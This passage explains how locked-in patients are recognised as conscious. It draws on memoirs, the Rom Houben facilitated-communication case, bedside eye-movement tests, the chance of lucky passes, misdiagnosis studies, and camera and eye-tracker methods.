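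Bauby's dictation is also evidence that he was conscious at the time. Whenever he dictated a passage he had prepared beforehand, he must have been planning, remembering and choosing words, and he could show this with one working eyelid. Tavalaro's account of the years before 1973 depends on her memory, as does anything Bauby wrote about the weeks after his stroke, when he could not dictate. A memoir can therefore establish that its author was conscious while producing it, but it can establish earlier consciousness only if the author's memories are accurate.

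### How long recognition takes

Bauby also founded a French association for people with locked-in syndrome, and a survey of 44 of its members produced the best-known figures on late diagnosis (León-Carrión et al., 2002, *The locked-in syndrome: a syndrome looking for a therapy*). Stroke had caused the condition in 86.4% of them and head injury in the rest. In 55% of cases a family member was the first to realise that the patient was conscious, and in 23% it was the treating physician. On average, the diagnosis came 78 days after the stroke or injury.

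The survey recorded when patients were diagnosed but not when they woke, so the 78-day delay may include time when they were unconscious. León-Carrión and colleagues believed that the delay was mainly due to misdiagnosis, but Gosseries and colleagues point out that some patients may have been barely awake at first, or had psychiatric symptoms that hid their abilities. Vigand spent two months in a coma, so if his doctors had recognised his condition on day 78, less than three weeks of the delay would have been their mistake.

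The delays also varied widely. Gosseries and colleagues add that several patients went undiagnosed for more than four years, which is hard to reconcile with a mean of 78 days. Three delays of four years would bring the mean for 44 people to about 100 days even if everyone else had been diagnosed immediately. Either "several" means two, or the average excludes some of the longest delays. In either case, a few very long delays can raise an average well above the typical delay, so the typical patient probably waited less than 78 days.

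The share of cases that relatives noticed first is also uncertain. *Conscious While Being Considered in an Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome for 20 Years* (Vanhaudenhuyse, Charland-Verville and colleagues, 2018) cites another study in which the figure was 33%. The 55% may be too high because associations learn of cases from families and health workers, so a patient with a devoted wife is more likely to be on the list than one with no visitors. The surveys also don't count relatives who were convinced they saw awareness but were wrong.

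Many patients die before they can take part in a survey. Gosseries and colleagues give a death rate of 76% for acute locked-in syndrome caused by a blood-vessel problem, with 87% of deaths in the first four months. Some of these patients may have been conscious for weeks without anyone knowing. Surveys also miss patients who live for years without being recognized as conscious.

The same selection affects the memoirs, even more severely. To write one, a patient has to survive, have some movement under control, meet someone who notices it, and find a helper with enough patience to take down a book. Nobody can work out from these memoirs how often doctors mistake a conscious patient for an unconscious one. For that, researchers have to re-examine whole groups of patients. In the group studies that Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues list, between 16% and 45% of patients thought to be unresponsive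 showed signs of awareness.

### Seven examinations after twenty years

Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues also describe a man whose doctors and nurses considered him unconscious for 20 years. In 1992, when he was about 21, a car accident caused bleeding in several parts of his brain, including an area behind the pons. He left intensive care after 24 days with a diagnosis of "coma vigil", an old name for the vegetative state.

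Six weeks after the accident, a nurse reported that he had moved his right hand when asked. The report did not change his diagnosis, and nobody recorded such a movement again. Repeating the request would have taken a minute and could have helped show whether the movement was a coincidence. At nine months, an examination found that he opened his eyes but did not respond reliably to commands, and his doctors declared the condition irreversible. He moved to a nursing home, where he received no physiotherapy, speech therapy or occupational therapy. His family and friends drifted away.

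The relatives of the patient's roommate thought the patient was conscious, so the nursing home's doctor sent him to Laureys's hospital in Liège. Examiners there assessed him seven times in one week with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (CRS-R), the standard 23-item bedside scale for distinguishing unresponsive, minimally conscious and recovered patients. He scored between 12 and 17 out of 23.

In all seven sessions he followed simple commands, such as closing his eyes, opening his mouth or lifting his thumb. He answered simple questions accurately in only two sessions, which were consecutive, first with cards marked "yes" and "no" and then with a buzzer. In three others he clearly tried to answer but was not accurate enough, and in the remaining two he did not communicate at all. An examiner who saw him on only one of those five days would have classed him as minimally conscious. The team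 tried several codes before finding that he did best by fixing his gaze on one of two cards, placed one above the other.

Brain scans supported the new diagnosis. His whole brain used glucose at 99.6% of the rate in healthy people, although parts of it, including the brainstem and thalamus, were less active than normal. An MRI showed damage to the midbrain tegmentum and smaller injuries elsewhere. The team concluded that he had incomplete locked-in syndrome and was "fully conscious".

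The first half of that conclusion is debatable. The man could move a wrist, a leg and a thumb, and could follow objects with his eyes sideways as well as up and down, which is far from the classic picture. The team concede that the diagnosis is hard to make from his behaviour alone. The tests weren't enough to show that he was "fully conscious" either, since nobody properly assessed his memory or reasoning. He knew his own name but not his age, the date, the season or where the hospital was. The team attribute this to his having had no calendar and no news of the world for 20 years. This is plausible, but brain damage could have the same effect.

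He also knew his roommate's name. If the two men met in the nursing home, he learned it after his injury, while the people around him thought he was unconscious. This is better evidence than anything on the scans that he was aware before the examination. It does not show how long he had been aware, because the roommate could have arrived recently.

Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues acknowledge that he might have recovered slowly over the years, unnoticed by any expert. He was quite likely truly unconscious in the early weeks, given the damage to his tegmentum. He could have been conscious for nearly all of the 20 years or only the last few, and unlike Tavalaro, he has not written an account that might help settle which.

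His doctors in 1992 had some excuse, because neurologists did not agree on criteria for the minimally conscious state until 2002, and the coma scale in common use was not sensitive enough to detect small signs of awareness. But the term "locked-in syndrome" had existed since 1966. The team's explanation is that a label such as "vegetative" is hard to remove once a patient has it. Nurses who had known the man for years kept using the term, while visitors who had no reason to believe it noticed signs of awareness that the nurses had missed.

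### The messages attributed to Rom Houben

In 1983, a car accident starved Rom Houben's brain of oxygen for several minutes, and doctors diagnosed a vegetative state. More than 20 years later, Laureys's team examined and scanned him and concluded that he was conscious. The staff at his care home first tried a switch that he could press with his right foot. He could press it, but spasms made it hard for him to let go (Dworschak, 2010, *Rettung für die Verschütteten*).

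Houben's carers then turned to facilitated communication, in which an assistant supports a disabled person's hand over a keyboard and claims to feel where the person is trying to move it. With a speech therapist holding his hand, Houben seemed to type whole sentences on a touchscreen. In November 2009 *Der Spiegel* published an interview with him. ABC News' *Words of Man Thought to be 'Vegetable' Were False* repeats its most famous line, in which Houben supposedly called the discovery of his condition "my second birth".

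Sceptics objected within days. Films showed Houben typing quickly while looking away from the screen or with his eyes closed. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called the method "Ouija board stuff" (Casert, 2009, *Coma recovery case attracts doubters*). Graham Powell of the British Psychological Society recommended a simple yes-no button, which Houben might use badly but nobody else could operate for him. The care home replied that this would be extremely limiting. Houben's mother, who enjoyed the black humour in the messages, was convinced that they came from her son.

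Laureys defended the messages. He told Casert that he had sent the therapist away, shown Houben some objects, and received the right answers when she returned. KPBS's *Story Of Book-Writing Coma Patient Debunked* (2010) reports a different account that he gave a few months later. The first object had been his car keys, and he now thought that the therapist might have been in the room and seen them. If she had, the right answer could have come from her instead of Houben.

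A proper test has to separate what the patient knows from what the facilitator knows. In February 2010, at the care home's request, members of the Belgian sceptics' group SKEPP helped conduct one. Houben's usual facilitator was unavailable, so a woman who had trained several of his facilitators took her place. Maarten Boudry, Roeland Termote and Willem Betz describe the test in Skeptical Inquirer (2010). Ordinary conversation went well before and after it. During the test, the facilitator left the room while the testers showed Houben a large printed word and read it aloud several times. When she returned, Houben's hand typed a real word, but the wrong one. A test with a simple drawing had the same result.

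A wrong answer alone doesn't prove that the facilitator wrote the messages, because a brain-injured man may be drowsy, forget the word or misunderstand the task. But this man was also supposedly holding fluent conversations and writing a book. The failure to name a drawing is consistent with that fluency only if the words came from someone who had not seen the drawing.

In a more telling part of the test, the testers hid the keyboard from the facilitator while Houben was partway through an answer. The typing immediately turned to gibberish and soon stopped. If Houben had been choosing the letters, blocking her view should have made little difference. One of Laureys's assistants later played words to Houben through headphones, so that only he could hear them, and he could not type those either.

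Laureys also ran his own tests over several weeks, to allow for days when Houben was too tired or confused to cooperate. According to Dworschak, Houben heard a word or saw one of 15 objects while the therapist was out of the room, and he never typed the right answer. He did not have the strength or muscle control to reach for the letters. Dworschak's article in *Der Spiegel* acknowledged that the statements in the magazine's earlier interview had not come from Houben.

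The therapist was probably not lying. In experiments described in Skeptical Inquirer, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to answer questions at random. Participants still tended to answer correctly, and denied that their knowledge had influenced them. The team also had volunteers act as facilitators for healthy partners. The volunteers did not know that their partners could not hear the questions, yet the answers were right more often than chance, and more often for easy questions than for hard ones. A facilitator feels movement in the hand she is holding, believes that the patient is causing it, and loses track of her own contribution.

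Laureys did not give up on the method entirely. He tested three patients with head injuries, and Dworschak reports that one of the others answered 15 control questions correctly. Laureys concluded that each case needs its own test. This is reasonable in principle, since a patient with some control of a hand might benefit from support. But Laureys declined to give Skeptical Inquirer the details and planned to publish them later, so the magazine's writers could not check whether the facilitator had any way of learning the answers.

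The invented interview resembled a genuine memoir in outline. It described a man trapped for years in a silent body and overjoyed when someone finally noticed. Readers could not have told from the content that a therapist had written it. Tavalaro's and Bauby's words deserve more trust because both made their own signals, and Vigand's do because he answered a stranger's arithmetic question before he wrote anything.

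The diagnosis had never rested on the typing, so the tests do not show that Houben was unconscious. Dworschak reports that Houben's brain activity looked only slightly different from a healthy person's, and that the researchers were still fairly sure he was aware. Boudry, Termote and Betz accept in Skeptical Inquirer that he may have had some limited consciousness. But staff told them that for two years every attempt to find a code in small movements of his eyes or other parts of his body had failed, so he had given no reliable testimony. If he was aware during those years, he had to listen to other people read out messages in his name and had no way to object.

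## Bedside tests: inferring awareness from residual eye movement

Rom Houben's typed messages failed as evidence because someone else was holding his hand. Nobody can steer a patient's eyes that way, and most locked-in patients can still move theirs up and down because the pathways for vertical gaze lie above the area the stroke usually damages. But eyes also move by reflex, and brainstem damage can make these movements very odd. An examiner who wants evidence of awareness needs a movement that depends on what the patient has just heard or seen, and that probably would not have happened otherwise.

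### The examination in order

The examiner first lifts the patient's eyelids by hand if they are closed, because a patient whose lids droop may be wide awake. The European Academy of Neurology recommends this for every patient who does not open their eyes, according to the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's summary, *European Academy of Neurology Guideline on the Diagnosis of Coma*. The academy strongly recommends it, though it grades the evidence "very low". That is reasonable, since lifting a lid is quick and harmless, and few researchers would run a trial of it.

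Some patients squeeze their eyes shut when an examiner tries to open them. The review *New Behavioral Signs of Consciousness in Patients with Severe Brain Injuries* describes 79 patients with long-lasting disorders of consciousness, of whom 19 resisted in this way. Six of the 19 had been diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, but the brain scans of five of these looked more like those of minimally conscious patients. Resistance may therefore be worth noting, but its absence means little after a brainstem stroke, which usually weakens the muscle that squeezes the eye shut.

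Next, the examiner asks the patient to look up or down, in an irregular order and with some long pauses to watch what the eyes do unprompted. The examiner should avoid glancing at the ceiling or pointing, because a patient who doesn't understand the words could still copy the glance or follow the finger.

Blinks need more care because they also occur by chance. At a typical rate of 15 blinks a minute, at least one would fall in the five seconds after a request about 70% of the time, so a single blink in reply is almost worthless as evidence. Three blinks followed by a pause are less likely to happen by chance, and the examiner can change the number from one request to the next. *New Behavioral Signs* reports a small study of 24 patients in which those who were minimally conscious blinked more than twice as often at rest as unresponsive patients in one session, and more than four times as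 often in another. The researcher who counted the blinks knew the diagnoses, so the difference may be exaggerated. If it is real, the patients most likely to be conscious are also the most likely to blink by chance after a request.

Once the patient has responded to several requests, the patient and examiner can agree on a code. Gosseries and colleagues suggest one blink for "yes" and two for "no", or looking up for "yes" and down for "no". *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* (Voity, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the blinks reversed. Either version works, but a new nurse who assumes the wrong one will misread every answer. Gosseries and colleagues therefore advise choosing the movement the patient makes best and having everybody use the same code. Looking up or down also has an advantage over counting blinks, because an involuntary blink after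 a deliberate one can turn a "yes" into a "no".

The examiner then checks the code by asking questions with known answers. Questions about the patient's life can mislead, because the patient may have forgotten the answer or the relative who supplied it may be wrong. Questions about what is happening in the room avoid both problems. It also helps to have one person ask the questions while another, who cannot hear them, writes down which way the eyes moved. Small eye movements are often ambiguous, and an examiner who knows the right answer may tend to see it.

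Finally, the examiner repeats all the tests on other days. *A Focus on Subtle Signs and Motor Behavior to Unveil Awareness* (Diserens, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) recommends a full examination at least three times a week, starting in intensive care 24 hours after doctors stop sedation.

### Telling deliberate movements from reflexes

Ocular bobbing is probably the most misleading reflex movement in these patients, because it occurs after damage to the pons, often in people who have also lost sideways gaze. Both eyes drop quickly and then drift slowly back to the middle. If this happens just after the examiner says "look down", it can look like a response to the command. In the typical form the fast movement is always downwards, so a quick upward glance on request is better evidence of awareness, especially if it happens each time the examiner asks and seldom otherwise. A conscious patient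 can have bobbing and still be able to look up when asked, so bobbing doesn't rule out awareness.

Roving eyes drift slowly together from side to side, with no target. Diserens and colleagues compare this to eye movement in light sleep. In one form, called ping-pong gaze, the eyes swing back and forth every few seconds. They attribute this to widespread damage that disconnects the cortex from the gaze centres in the brainstem. Roving is less likely to cause confusion in classic locked-in patients, because they cannot move their eyes sideways. If the eyes rove freely, the parts of the pons that control sideways gaze still work, and the patient probably has a different injury.

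A patient may also blink when a hand moves suddenly towards the face. Vanhaudenhuyse, Giacino and colleagues (2008) concluded, in the words of their title, that "blink to visual threat does not herald consciousness in the vegetative state". Relatives understandably take the blink as a sign that the patient sees the hand and fears it.

Turning the head produces another reflex. When an examiner turns an unconscious patient's head to the left, the eyes swing to the right and keep pointing roughly where they were, if the brainstem is working. The balance organs in the inner ear drive this movement, which does not require the cortex. A visitor who turns the patient's face while trying to catch their eye can mistake the reflex for a sign of awareness, so anyone testing whether a patient can follow an object should keep the head still and move the object.

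The head-turning reflex can also help explain why a patient does not look up when asked. If the patient's eyes rise when the examiner tips the head forward, the eye muscles and their nerves must be working, so the failure must have another cause. The pathway that carries the command to those nerves may be damaged, or the patient may not have heard, understood or tried.

Examiners also make the opposite mistake of taking deliberate eye movements for reflexes. Gosseries and colleagues warn that this may happen because many patients with severe brainstem damage stiffen their arms and legs in a fixed posture, which is a reflex. Diserens and colleagues explain that the posture is a poor guide in these patients. It suggests widespread damage to the hemispheres when the brainstem is healthy, but a brainstem stroke can produce it without damaging them.

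### What the standard scale asks of the eyes

The CRS-R turns these observations into items with fixed rules. The table lists the visual and communication items from the official record form, Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *JFK Coma Recovery Scale* (2020), ordered from simplest to most demanding.

| Item | What the patient has to do | What a pass indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Visual 1: startle | Blink or flinch at a sudden threat | Reflex only |
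| Visual 2: fixation | Shift the gaze to a target in a new place and hold it there for over two seconds, at least twice | Minimally conscious minus |
| Visual 3: pursuit | Follow a moving mirror without losing it, at least twice | Minimally conscious minus |
| Visual 4: reaching | Move an arm or leg towards an object | Minimally conscious minus |
| Visual 5: object recognition | Look at or touch whichever object the examiner names | Minimally conscious plus |
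| Communication 1: intentional | Clearly respond to at least two of six yes/no questions, whether or not the answers are right | Minimally conscious plus |
| Communication 2: functional | Answer all six questions correctly | Emergence from the minimally conscious state |

A patient who can only move their eyes could in principle get full marks for vision, communication, following commands and attention, but would score only 14 out of 23 because they would get nothing for the limbs or the mouth. The total is therefore a bad measure of how conscious a paralysed person is. Wannez, Heine and colleagues (2017), in *The Repetition of Behavioral Assessments in Diagnosis of Disorders of Consciousness*, ignored the total and based each diagnosis on the particular items the patient passed. They note that a proposed cut-off of 8 points misclassified 7% of patients.

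A zero can also reflect either impaired awareness or a physical barrier to responding, such as having both arms in plaster when the examiner tests reaching. In its answers to common questions about the scale, Shirley Ryan AbilityLab (2020), a rehabilitation hospital in Chicago, tells examiners to leave items blocked in this way blank, add a code for the reason, and not calculate a total.

### The mirror and the stare

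Examiners used to test pursuit with whatever they had to hand, such as a pen or a finger, but patients follow a mirror more often. Among 38 minimally conscious patients who could follow something with their eyes, 36 followed a mirror, 25 followed a person and 21 followed an object. Eleven followed only the mirror, so an examiner without one would have recorded no pursuit in them.

The Coma Science Group (2022), Laureys's team in Liège, gives detailed instructions for its own short scale. The examiner moves the mirror slowly from side to side and then up and down, taking at least four seconds over each sweep and making sure patients can always see their reflection. The vertical sweeps are essential in locked-in syndrome because a patient with the classic form will fail every horizontal one.

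The mirror may work partly because it makes eye movements look smoother, and examiners recognise smooth pursuit more easily than jerky pursuit. In *Why use a mirror to assess visual pursuit*, Cruse, Fattizzo and colleagues asked healthy volunteers to follow either a mirror or a ball, sometimes while doing a difficult memory task in which they compared each item with the one two places earlier. The volunteers' eyes paused more briefly when they followed their own faces, so the movement looked smoother. The researchers also tested a version of the more obvious explanation, that a person's own face grabs attention, much as their own name does. If following one's own face took less mental effort, the volunteers should have done better on the memory task with the mirror, but they did equally well with the mirror and the ball.

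Healthy volunteers can easily follow a ball, so the experiment cannot rule out that a face also helps a barely alert patient to start looking. Either way, following a mirror doesn't show that patients recognise themselves, because they may just find a moving face interesting.

Specialists disagree about whether fixation alone shows awareness. A patient who passes only this item has looked at something for a couple of seconds, and the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, can turn the eyes towards a bright or moving object with little help from the cortex. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can look towards a light that they insist they cannot see. But holding the gaze on a target each time it appears in a new place is more than a simple reflex, and minimally conscious patients often do it. Definitions of fixation also differ. The CRS-R requires the patient to hold the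 gaze for a set time, while Diserens and colleagues accept any clear shift from one point to another.

Fixation alone seems too weak to establish that a patient is aware. Pursuit is somewhat stronger evidence because the eyes have to keep following a moving target. A correct answer to a question is much stronger evidence than either, because reflexes could produce one only by chance.

### How easily luck can pass the test

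Suppose a patient looks up for "yes" and down for "no". The examiner asks six questions of the kind Aubinet and colleagues quote, such as "Am I clapping my hand right now?" If the eyes are moving at random, each answer has a one in two chance of being right, so the chance of getting all six right is (½)⁶, or 1 in 64 (about 1.6%).

A patient who understands nothing has a 1/64 chance of passing one session by guesswork, and repeating the test, as every guideline recommends, raises the chance of passing at least once. Over five sessions, the chance of failing every time is (63/64)⁵, or about 92.4%, which leaves a 7.6% chance of at least one pass. In a unit with 13 such patients tested over five sessions each, the staff should expect about one of them to pass.

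Two passes in a row are far more convincing. The probability of passing any two given sessions by chance is 1/64 × 1/64, or 1 in 4,096. A series of five sessions contains four consecutive pairs, so the probability of two consecutive passes somewhere in the series is higher, at roughly 1 in 1,000.

All these figures assume that the eyes are equally likely to go up or down, which may not be true. If a patient's gaze keeps drifting upwards and the right answer to all six questions is "yes", the patient will pass every time, so the correct answers must include both "yes" and "no". With three of each, a patient who always looks up will get three out of six. Strict alternation is also a poor choice, because eyes that rise and fall in a steady rhythm could match it. The safest method is to toss a coin before each question to decide whether to clap or keep still. Any pattern of eye movements unrelated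 to the questions then has exactly a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six answers, however lopsided it is.

Conscious patients can fail the six-out-of-six rule because they also make mistakes. A patient who answers 90% of questions correctly has a 53% chance of passing one session and a 28% chance of passing both of two sessions. At 80% accuracy, the chance of passing one session falls to 26%.

Adding up the answers across sessions would waste less information than marking each session pass or fail. A patient who gets 24 out of 30 answers right over five sessions, with at least one mistake in each, fails every session. Yet someone guessing would do as well only about once in 1,400 attempts, so the individual answers, if recorded, would be good evidence of understanding. The official threshold makes more sense for testing whether a patient can communicate dependably enough to make decisions,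 where one wrong answer in five would be alarming.

### How often examiners are wrong

Published error rates depend heavily on which diagnostic methods the researchers compared. *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state* (Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues, 2009) compared diagnoses that doctors, nurses and therapists in Belgian hospitals had agreed on from everyday observations with the results of a single CRS-R examination by a researcher. Of 44 patients whom the staff unanimously considered vegetative, 18 (41%) showed signs of awareness on the CRS-R.

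The researchers knew the staff's diagnosis before they examined each patient, so they may have looked harder for signs of awareness in patients diagnosed as vegetative. One of the scale's developers took part in the study, though not in collecting the data. The scale offers some protection against wishful thinking, because a patient has to follow the same command on three out of four trials for the response to count.

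In eight of the 18 patients, purposeful eye movement was the only sign of awareness the researchers found. Five of them followed a target and three only fixed their gaze on one. If fixation is not counted as a sign of awareness, the error rate falls from 41% to 34%. The dispute over fixation therefore matters a great deal to a few patients but does not change the main finding.

Schnakers and colleagues also report that mistakes were significantly more common in long-standing cases (14 of 29) than in recent ones (4 of 15). But those counts are too small to support the claim. A standard chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.17, so a gap this large would often arise by chance.

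Wannez and colleagues compared a single examination on the scale with repeated ones. They examined 123 patients, on average four years after the injury, at least six times within ten days, and used the best diagnosis from the six examinations as the reference. Of the 62 patients who seemed unresponsive at the first examination, 22 (35%) showed signs of awareness in a later one. Sixteen of the 22 followed a command, so those 16 were not borderline cases diagnosed from eye movement alone.

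Across all 123 patients, the first examination gave too low a diagnosis in 36%. The figure fell to 24% after two examinations, 17% after three, 9% after four and 5% after five, and the team recommends at least five. Each of the six examinations, taken alone, missed the best diagnosis in 31% to 37% of patients, with no trend from first to last, so the improvement was not due to recovery during the ten days.

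The reference diagnosis is biased upward because it is always the highest result. Another examination can raise it but never lower it, and one mistaken observation can reclassify an unresponsive patient as minimally conscious. To check for this, Wannez and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 100 patients who had reached their best diagnosis at least twice, and the number of examinations still mattered. The error rate also depends on how many examinations the researchers perform. Among 58 patients who had a seventh examination, the first diagnosis was too low in 48%, and two patients did not reach their best result until the seventh.

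Wannez and colleagues counted a patient as having emerged from the minimally conscious state only after two consecutive passes. Six patients passed once, by communicating or using an object correctly, and then failed. If all 61 patients who were initially minimally conscious had guessed at six questions in each of six sessions, five or six would have passed at least once by luck. Most severely injured patients don't give six clear answers, so luck probably explains fewer of the single passes than that. But it could explain some, so the team was right to require a second pass.

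In *The misdiagnosis of prolonged disorders of consciousness by a clinical consensus*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2020) compared the staff's opinion with the results of one CRS-R examination and of repeated examinations. Among patients whom the staff considered unresponsive, 22 were diagnosed as minimally conscious after one examination and 34 after repeated ones. A single session with the CRS-R, the best available scale, would have missed 12 of the 34.

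These studies measured how often a careful examination finds behaviour that a less careful one missed, not awareness itself. All of them count a patient who is aware but never moves as correctly diagnosed. They also provide little evidence about locked-in syndrome. Only 16 of the 103 patients in the study by Schnakers and colleagues had brain damage from any ordinary kind of stroke.

### Shorter scales and subtler signs

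A full CRS-R examination took Wannez's team 25 to 50 minutes, so five are hard to fit in on a busy ward. The Simplified Evaluation of Consciousness Disorders (SECONDs) is a shorter alternative that keeps the most common signs. According to *New Behavioral Signs*, 99% of long-term minimally conscious patients show at least one of just five signs on the CRS-R. SECONDs has eight items, two of them conditional, which Sanz, Aubinet and colleagues (2021) describe in *SECONDs Administration Guidelines*.

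Aubinet and colleagues report that diagnoses from SECONDs agreed well with those from the full scale, with kappa values of 0.78 and 0.85. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. The short scale is less suited to someone with a brainstem stroke, because two of its five signs are locating a painful spot and making purposeful movements such as scratching, which a paralysed patient cannot do. Such a patient can be assessed only on fixation, pursuit and following commands.

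The revised Motor Behavior Tool counts movements too slight to score on the CRS-R. The positive signs listed by Diserens and colleagues include any spontaneous movement that looks intentional, any pursuit or fixation, a defensive gesture when the examiner presses on a nail bed, and more movement than usual when a familiar person speaks. A sign has to be observed only once to count.

*New Behavioral Signs* describes a trial with 30 patients in which the tool detected signs of remaining mental activity in 75% of those whom the CRS-R had classed as comatose or unresponsive. Two-thirds of the patients with such signs later had a good outcome. This supports the view that the signs are meaningful, but it doesn't prove that the patients were already aware when tested, because a brain in fairly good condition might produce a defensive movement before awareness returns.

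Dropping the requirement for repeated responses also removes the main protection against chance results. Someone who watches a restless patient for long enough will see at least one movement that looks deliberate. The tool seems well suited to deciding which patients to examine further, but much less suited to determining whether a particular patient is conscious.

### Watching the face with a camera

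Cheng, Swarna and colleagues (2025), in *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients*, used software called SeeMe instead of a human observer to detect movement. It tracks individual pores on the face, with a resolution of about 0.2 millimetres. The team enrolled 37 comatose patients, 27 of them with head injuries, and played them three commands through headphones: to open their eyes, stick out their tongue and smile. They played each command ten times, at least half a minute apart. If the relevant part of the face moved after at least three of the ten, the session counted as a response.

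SeeMe detected eye-opening in 30 of 36 patients, and the hospital's clinicians detected it in 25. (The paper reports these as 85.7% and 71.4%, which are the percentages for 35 patients, not 36.) In the 24 patients where both detected it, SeeMe was 4.1 days earlier on average. For mouth movements the lead was 8.3 days, but that comparison included only seven patients, and the clinicians were first in two of them.

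The eye-opening result is weaker evidence of awareness than it sounds, because patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome also open their eyes, and any voice may rouse a sleeper, whatever the words. Cheng and colleagues used the clinicians' notes to identify eye-opening in response to speech or without any stimulus. SeeMe's four-day lead could therefore be in detecting arousal rather than awareness.

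The researchers tried to answer this objection by training a second program to identify which command the patient had heard from facial movements alone. It was right 81% of the time for opening the eyes, 47% for smiling and 37% for sticking out the tongue, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among three commands. If the patients had understood all three commands, their responses should have been easier to tell apart. A program biased towards the most common answer would also have high accuracy for one command and low accuracy for the others. Well over half of the usable videos were of the eye command, although the team adjusted the training data to compensate.

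Repeated testing is also a problem here, because each patient had about seven usable videos of the eye command. If a stray twitch passed for a response in one trial out of ten, about 7% of videos would contain three such twitches and count as positive. Roughly four patients in ten would then have at least one false detection. The true rate of stray twitches may be much lower, but the example shows how a sensitive instrument and a lenient rule can together produce false detections.

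SeeMe is still promising for paralysed patients, because a tired doctor could easily miss an eyelid movement of half a millimetre. Two trained raters who watched the recordings without knowing SeeMe's results agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.44). For someone with a brainstem stroke, the most useful version would ask for a specific number of eyelid movements, such as two blinks.

### Eye trackers and pupils

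An eye tracker uses an infrared camera to detect where on a screen a person is looking. Patients who can control their gaze can type by resting it on one letter after another. Nobody has to touch them or interpret a twitch, so the method avoids the flaw in facilitated communication.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a 59-year-old man in *Multidisciplinary rehabilitation and eye tracker-assisted communication in locked-in syndrome*. Four months after a stroke in the brainstem and several other areas, he could communicate only by blinking for "yes" and "no". He began with one ten-minute session a day with the eye tracker, learning to hold his gaze on a target. Within a week he could select his own name. After one to two months he was choosing words and icons to express simple needs. By the third month he was doing more than five sessions a day, each 30 to 60 minutes long, and writing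 short messages to people online.

The team did not record his typing speed or how accurately he selected targets, so their report cannot show how much of his progress came from better eye control, general recovery or practice with the machine. It does show how badly an early examination can underestimate a patient. An examiner who saw only his blinks in the first week could not have known that he would be sending messages three months later. Changes in lighting or posture disturb eye trackers, and the software has to wait long enough to tell a chosen letter from a passing glance.

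Patients can also answer with their pupils, without moving their eyes. Pupils widen slightly during mental effort, and few people can widen them just by deciding to. In 2013 Josef Stoll and colleagues used this to let patients answer yes-or-no questions. After each question, the patient saw the words "yes" and "no" in turn, each with a sum to work out. The patient did the sum only while the right answer was showing, and a camera recorded when the pupils widened. The method worked without any training for some of the seven locked-in patients the team tested. The team also used it to detect a response to commands in one minimally conscious patient.

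To answer this way, the patient has to follow the question, remember the rule, and do arithmetic only at the right moment. A series of correct answers is therefore excellent evidence of awareness, but failure is very weak evidence against it. Bleeding in the pons can also shrink the pupils to pinpoints, which makes small changes difficult to measure in patients who might need the method.

### Why a conscious patient may fail

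A conscious patient may fail a test because of aphasia, but also for many other reasons. *CRSR-FAST*, Bodien and Giacino's shortened version of the scale for intensive care, has codes for recording why a patient failed a test or was not tested. The codes include loss of sensation, physical restriction, illness and not speaking the examiner's language.

A patient whose stroke extends into the midbrain may be unable to look up or down, or to raise their eyelids. If any other movement survives, such as a slight turn of the head or pressure from one finger, the examiner can use that movement for the same requests and the same yes/no code.

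The clot that causes locked-in syndrome can also cause blindness. The basilar artery ends by dividing into two branches that supply the visual areas at the back of the brain, so a blockage near the top of the artery may destroy both the movement fibres and the visual cortex. The patient's eyes look normal, but the patient cannot follow a mirror or use cards or a letter board, and yet may look up promptly when asked. A blockage of the basilar artery can also cause deafness, because one of its branches supplies the inner ear. A deaf patient may follow a mirror but not respond to spoken requests, so the examiner should try written instructions as well as spoken ones.

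Fatigue and changing alertness probably account for many of the failures that Wannez and colleagues found. Gosseries and colleagues reproduce a brain scan of a 13-year-old girl with a massive brainstem haemorrhage. Her cortex was using glucose normally while her alertness varied so much that she had difficulty communicating by eye code. The time of day may matter too. Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues list an earlier study that compared morning and afternoon examinations and found signs of awareness in two of seven apparently unresponsive patients.

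Sedatives can hide awareness or temporarily abolish it. Cheng and colleagues paused sedation for at least 15 to 30 minutes before a session when it was safe, whereas Diserens and colleagues advise 24 hours. Some sedatives wear off within minutes, but others take many hours, especially after days of treatment, so a patient may still be heavily drugged half an hour after the infusion stops. Long-term patients may also be on sedatives. The man whom doctors considered unconscious for 20 years was taking a sleeping drug throughout the week in which he finally answered questions.

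Such obstacles are common. Of 49 patients in an acute rehabilitation unit, 37 had at least one condition that could mask awareness, and 15 had more than one. Besides aphasia, these conditions included nerve or muscle diseases, seizures without visible convulsions, and frontal lobe damage that leaves people awake but with almost no drive to move. Examiners can sometimes work around one of these problems by changing the question or the movement they ask for. But a patient who is blind, deaf and unable to move the eyes would fail every version of the examination, no matter how aware they were.

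## The patients' own answers: cognition, inner speech and wellbeing in locked-in syndrome

Once a locked-in patient can answer reliably with their eyes, an examiner can find out much more than whether they are conscious. Psychologists can test the patient's memory and reasoning, and researchers can ask what the patient's life is like.

### Turning ordinary tests into eye tests

*The use of P300-based BCIs in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* points out that all the standard tests of mental ability require some movement in reply. People normally answer by speaking, writing, drawing or arranging objects. To test a locked-in patient, a psychologist has to change how the patient answers without changing what the test measures.

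Adapting a test for these patients is fairly easy when it is already multiple choice. In one vocabulary test, people hear a word and pick the matching picture from four. The examiner can point to each picture in turn until the patient signals. Part of the Doors and People Test, which measures memory, has people study photographs of doors and later pick them out from similar ones. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how well someone can discover a hidden rule and abandon it when it changes. The person matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether the match was right. Patients can choose a card by blinking.

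Digit span, a test of short-term memory, is harder to adapt. The examiner reads out a list of numbers, and the person repeats it forwards or backwards. A patient who selects each number with an eye movement has to wait for the examiner to reach it while keeping the rest of the list in mind. Healthy people would probably do worse too if they had to answer so slowly.

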